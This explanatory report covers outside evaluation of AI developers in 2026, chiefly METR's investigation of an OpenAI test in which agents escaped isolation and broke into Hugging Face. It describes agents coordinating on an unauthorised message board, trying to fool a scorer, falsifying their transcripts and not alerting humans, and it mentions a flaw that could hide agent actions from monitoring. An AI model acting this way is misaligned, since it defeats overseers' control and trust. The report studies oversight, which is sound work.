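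Anthropic volunteered for most of these reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's 2026 policy requires an independent review when a model both counts as "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and has a report that Anthropic considers "significantly redacted". A report with a weak argument would not trigger the requirement if Anthropic published it in full.

### Four companies at once

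In February 2026 METR began an assessment in which METR itself, rather than a developer, would write the main argument about risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, in line with its earlier criticism of testing tied to product launches. METR also thinks evaluators can repeat such assessments at regular intervals.

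Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and supervised them, and how fast progress was. METR ran four of its own benchmarks and two others, and gave agents eight open-ended challenges. It combined the results with public evidence and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

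METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small changes for accuracy or to add information. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept running against a determined effort to stop them.

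When it tested GPT-4 three years earlier, ARC Evals had access to early versions of one model and no right to publish anything. METR now had access to internal models from four companies and final say over its own text. It was still a small organisation, so this work evidently did not need a large staff once the companies agreed to it. But the review covered only one month, so it doesn't show that METR could monitor four companies all year.

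METR still took some important facts on trust. For example, it relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. In 2025, Anthropic had to correct its answer to a similar question after METR asked for details.

### The price of good relations

METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. A company could have withdrawn for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The option to withdraw may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but it would appeal most to a company with something embarrassing to hide.

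Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR's promise to disclose removals covered only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says some interesting details supporting its main points were removed without a note. The Frontier Risk Report was less open about removals than Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which marked every cut in the text.

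The need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected METR's smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought the matter important enough, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or ability. A customer or regulator would not learn from the report which of the four companies had the worst problems.

METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It lists these omissions among the effects of its working relationships, which suggests that it might have included some of the claims if it had not needed the companies' cooperation, though a careful editor might have cut them anyway. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

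METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026, which each company could decline under the terms of the pilot.

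## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolation, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

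OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, a benefit METR values at about $400,000.

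### Two days that became six

The investigators eventually had two main sources of evidence. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, containing more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset.

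Most of this material came late. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more, and got the full message board only late on the last day. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August METR proposed a wider set of data, but OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time to assemble. METR agreed to continue without it as long as the report described the gap.

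During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team measured that gap. It picked 100 messages at random, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agents that wrote six more.

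The team learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two planned days would have omitted this. METR credits OpenAI's willingness to share data, but the prospect of the investigators reporting publicly that they had seen less than a third of the activity may also have helped.

### What the agents were after

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their original task was to break into test software using one specified flaw, which was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers. OpenAI had not set up an automated scorer to read their transcripts, but the agents assumed that one would do so and disqualify them, so they tried to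 fool it.

OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal test solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate, so its correction of OpenAI's account is plausible but tentative.

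The evidence of coordination is stronger. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the team picked at random had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, although agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

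About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

### What OpenAI could not have shown alone

Outside confirmation matters more for conclusions that help OpenAI than for the number of agents and messages. OpenAI could have published those numbers itself, and few people would have suspected it of exaggerating. Hugging Face also had its own evidence of the attack, including about 17,600 automated actions.

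One such conclusion is that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely showed any interest in deceiving people. Another is that the impossible tasks helped cause the misbehaviour, a question METR examined at OpenAI's request. If OpenAI had been the only one to report either conclusion, it might have seemed to be making excuses. The tracing exercise also gave readers a reason, beyond the company's word, to believe that OpenAI had not left out the worst transcripts.

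But the finding about deceiving people is less certain than it looks. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

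By the third visit, the investigators had most of the transcripts they needed but not enough human time to read them. More experts would have helped then, but could have done little on the first visit, when OpenAI had not yet supplied the evidence.

### METR's list, item by item

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a post on what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The post also covered how investigators should share their findings. The table compares the main items in the post with what the team got.

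| What an investigation needs | What the team got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | Just over 90% of the agents' message board activity from 7 to 13 July; one transcript from before 6 July |
| Use of the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Training data and conditions | Some background on how OpenAI trained the research model, but no search of the training data; how training produced the behaviour was outside the agreed scope |
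| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, spread over less than three weeks |
| The right to publish | Free to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the team could not put the model in similar situations to see whether it would misbehave again.

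The investigators' lack of training data limited them more, because METR's list covers why an incident happened as well as what happened. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they followed orders from the message board. The investigators could not pursue this. They also heard that models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. Searching the training data might have shown whether training had rewarded this behaviour. METR's list also includes removing parts of the data and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes.

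The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system that agents were already using to pass messages. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of that system. OpenAI paused some tests, wiped the system, and approved a restart on 7 July. The tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face began that day. METR describes these events but does not judge the decision to restart.

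OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The admission is credible, but METR's investigation does not settle whether OpenAI left anything out about its own mistakes, because METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. In that report, OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

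### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, how large the agents' budgets were and how often their computing environments restarted. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

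OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This went further than in 2025, when METR said Anthropic's comments had not affected its tone. METR published both an early and a revised version of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's documents. The Hugging Face report gives only the dates of its drafts, so readers cannot tell how many changes fixed mistakes and how many softened criticism.

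METR says in a footnote that it relies on good working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, though METR does not identify any decision that would otherwise have been different. METR also calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation, and readers may reasonably discount that praise a little. The right to publish was still in dispute that autumn. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators inside their companies could say.

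### How aviation does it

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, investigates civil aviation accidents without needing an invitation. Airlines have to report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, and it decides which questions to ask. Manufacturers and airlines send specialists to help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but they do not take part in writing the report. If public safety requires it, the NTSB can publish a trade secret after hearing the company's objections.

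A similar body for AI could have examined OpenAI's decision to restart its tests without depending on the company to invite it back. It could also have chosen which incidents to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But METR has no legal powers, so it can investigate an incident inside a company only if the developer agrees.

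An AI board with legal powers would still have to find investigators, and it would compete with METR, Redwood and the developers for the same few people. The NTSB borrows expertise from manufacturers even though it can recruit from a much larger and older profession. An AI board might also need developers' models to read the evidence, as METR did.

Speed is another difficulty. A final report on an air crash often takes a year or more, and in that time an AI developer may replace the models involved in an incident. But crash investigators usually publish a preliminary report within about a month, and METR published its report four weeks after the agreement. Like a preliminary crash report, it describes what happened in detail and leaves most of the causes open.

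### Anthropic's four incidents

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for the investigation when it found some that its first search had missed. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

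METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more access than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

Anthropic's study of its own models shows how useful the missing items on METR's list can be. The company had first said its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its researchers later re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, varying the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's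 beliefs. It also examined its training data and found no single cause.

These are still a company's conclusions about its own models. In October 2026, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described METR's inquiry as under way. As of 23 November, METR's list of its work included no report on the Anthropic incidents.

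## Evaluators inside the companies: the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. His first step was to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, announced the same day that his company would follow Anthropic's example, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

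Both promises went well beyond the six days that METR's investigators had just spent at OpenAI, but CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or how they would report. Anthropic published its terms in mid-October, and OpenAI announced its own in November.

### A trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried embedding evaluators on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept the computers it issued them on the premises.

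This access was enough to find several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published.

The terms for publication were much more restrictive than the terms for access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that anything had been redacted.

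### What the evaluators asked for

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. They want independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation.

METR proposed more specific terms on 14 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should be open about redactions and the limits on their access. METR also published a plan that month for assessing how badly a developer's agents might behave. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access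 to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the models' training code.

METR's own experience explains much of this list. It interviewed only one employee for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, and after the summer pilot at OpenAI it could not disclose the redactions. Private interviews matter because employees are less likely to contradict the official account in front of a manager.

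### The companies' fear of leaks

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. This was more control than their September statements had suggested. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take know-how to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

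Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, though it had not allowed that disclosure in the summer pilot.

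The two accounts partly describe different dates. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October, a week before it published its terms. The accounts also partly describe the same power in different words, because a right to remove trade secrets can amount to editorial control when the evidence is itself a trade secret. For example, evaluators need to know whether a developer penalises its models for suspicious reasoning during training, but competitors might like to know that too.

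Evaluators can themselves reduce some of the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes restricting most logins to approved devices, limiting which programs can run on staff computers, and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. These measures protect files, but researchers could still reveal what they remember about how a developer trains its models. That may be why the companies were also considering chaperones and exclusive assignments.

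### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced a three-tier system for evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and close to the same access as an employee.

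METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the system began, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with these six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's earlier reviews.

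The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

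Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, but these redactions can still remove a lot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, calls METR's November study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic "heavily redacted". If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so without revealing the missing text. Readers then know that the cut matters but still cannot judge the evidence themselves.

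SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, has a much weaker position. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish the new review. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights.

Anthropic's caution is reasonable, since a careless report on biological weapons could help someone build one. But it could keep a right to remove dangerous details without having a veto over the conclusions. The prospect of promotion also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company in its first report. New evaluators therefore lack a guarantee that they can publish bad news, even though they need it most.

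### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators when it dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang in early October. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

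Balesni reported a similar conversation and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this version. It repeated that the three had mishandled sensitive information and said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

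OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since employees whose job includes helping investigators may see a disclosure as ordinary work while the company sees it as a breach of procedure. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi reports that a research leader at OpenAI said in a staff memo that they "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

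### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations would receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Each organisation has its own task and terms.

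Apollo's team of six will spend its four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will see relevant code and training data, training records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models.

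OpenAI limits this access to agreed questions, models and periods. It can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can meet, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

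METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR decides what to investigate within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI had yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

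Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the evaluators' main requests with what METR received at Anthropic and what OpenAI offered in November.

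| What evaluators asked for | METR's terms at Anthropic | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access like an employee's | Close to that of the company's own risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and systems, depending on the assessor |
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI |
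| Control over findings | METR publishes without approval | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits and redactions | METR can describe its access and publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The biggest difference concerns what employees say in conversation. If an employee tells Apollo that colleagues ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company control over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account, since a mistake that nobody wrote down may leave no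 record for Apollo to find.

Assessors also have no access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work informally. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. None is therefore an audit of the company in the sense that Brundage and colleagues propose. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to one by examining how test results influence decisions to release models.

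The dismissed researchers also see the November terms as a retreat. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outsiders negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team as well as the staff they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

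OpenAI says that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Anthropic also had no such standards to follow, but it gave METR more access.

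The evaluators also asked for protection from retaliation, which is harder to write into a contract because a developer can decline to invite back an evaluator whose report it dislikes. With short pilots like OpenAI's, the developer has that option more often.

### Payment and personal ties

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty tests what models can do, attacks their safeguards, and checks whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays for this work directly and is also Accenture's business partner. It justified the payment by saying that the work is important and urgent, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes one such pool, funded by the developers.

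This arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's own standards. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may matter little to its overall income, but a harsh report could still damage a commercial relationship that both companies value. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

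METR still takes no payment from the companies, and Anthropic says that METR and other nonprofit evaluators were planning to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it means charitable donors are paying to check some of the richest companies in the world. It also favours well-funded organisations like METR over smaller groups that would have to charge.

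Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for a developer to have tried to buy its assessor. thezvi also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers.

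People in the field also have personal ties to one another. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics have also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk.

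A company outside this circle, such as a traditional auditor, would have fewer friends at the developers but would probably know less about where to look. Disclosing the ties and keeping people with the closest ones off particular assessments would preserve more expertise than excluding them altogether.

### Whether six people are enough

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that employee-level access gives six people far more material than they can read, especially while they are designing their own tests. Large banks, the model Anthropic cites, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell still welcomed the arrangement as a pilot.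 John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling it the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right about the volume. At 50 hours per million tokens of transcript, six people each working 1,700 hours a year could read about 200 million tokens a year if they did nothing else. Reading the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident alone could take the whole team years.

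Even ten times as many people couldn't read everything, so any team has to take samples and use AI models for much of the reading. But Greenblatt wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that the models' analyses often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

Sampling works better than Krell suggests, as long as evaluators can choose the sample. He describes security auditors who report on whatever they had time to reach, which may not be typical of the rest. A random sample avoids this bias, and its precision depends mainly on its own size, so 3,000 clean records provide about as much evidence about 100 million sessions as about one million. Six people with direct access to the logs can draw such a sample, which a much larger team could not do if it received only records the developer selected.

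Random sampling is unlikely to find a single bad decision, such as restarting tests despite warning signs, so evaluators need someone to tell them where to look. Freedom to talk to staff can therefore partly make up for a small team, and a list of approved employees may be a more serious restriction than it first appears. Six people could reasonably check a few important claims about Anthropic at a time, but not vouch for the whole company.

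Evaluators would be in short supply if other developers wanted the same service. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. McAleese counted only 31 technical staff at METR in 2025, so it could barely have filled those places even if it had dropped all its other work. Teams of 20, which might be closer to what Krell has in mind, would take 100 people.

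A rule against working at two developers at once would make the shortage worse. If it applied to individuals, each developer that wanted a permanent team would need its own evaluators. One team could still cover all five developers by spending four months at each, but each company would be without evaluators for 16 of every 20 months. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not embed staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and five developers would need five separate evaluation organisations of comparable skill.

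Confidentiality reduces what each evaluator can contribute even without such a rule. Anthropic's agreement separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The six therefore cannot show most of their colleagues a puzzling result or ask them whether they have seen the same thing at another company. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can draw on less of METR's expertise than METR's name on the report might suggest.

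## METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

METR had already spent two months on another study at Anthropic when the company gave six METR evaluators company computers in October. For that earlier study, METR was using Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of the company's next models. METR published the results on 5 November. They are directly relevant to Anthropic's denial in the Opus 5.5 system card that AI had doubled its pace.

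### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

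Anthropic gave METR its internal models' benchmark scores, training compute figures, data on the efficiency of its algorithms over time, headcounts, staff code output and forecasts for a future model. thezvi, who quotes METR's list, adds that METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics. METR also met often with the two researchers it believes know most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases where it considered the information too sensitive.

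The data included models that nobody outside Anthropic could have tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The programme allows only limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports, but in this study Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. Its heavy cuts here are therefore poor evidence of how redaction will work under the programme.

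### How METR got 1.9

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. Plotting each model's score against its date gives a line whose slope is the rate of progress. METR compared two slopes:

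acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

The estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

The acceleration estimate is the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate, so it depends equally on both. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than Anthropic's scores suggest, the same recent progress gives an acceleration of only 1.5. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

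The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump in progress with Mythos and no change in the rate otherwise.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets about 1.4.

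| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump with Mythos | About 1.4 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

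According to Rodriguez, most of METR's alternative analyses came out near two. METR's judgement still spans a wider range than its statistical interval, presumably because the interval doesn't account for doubts about what the index measures. The index covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. The index could also miss real progress. METR noted that scores in mathematics had not accelerated much even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

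### Computing power or AI

Training with more computing power usually produces better models, whether or not AI helps with the research, and Anthropic is certainly using more. But if compute grows at its old rate, progress should continue at about the old rate, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it grew faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and it is "confident" that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It does not express such confidence in its other conclusions about causes.

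This does not fully answer Ord, because one unusually large training run could raise the line for a while even if compute grew at its usual rate over the longer term. An outsider would want to know the size and date of each run to settle the point.

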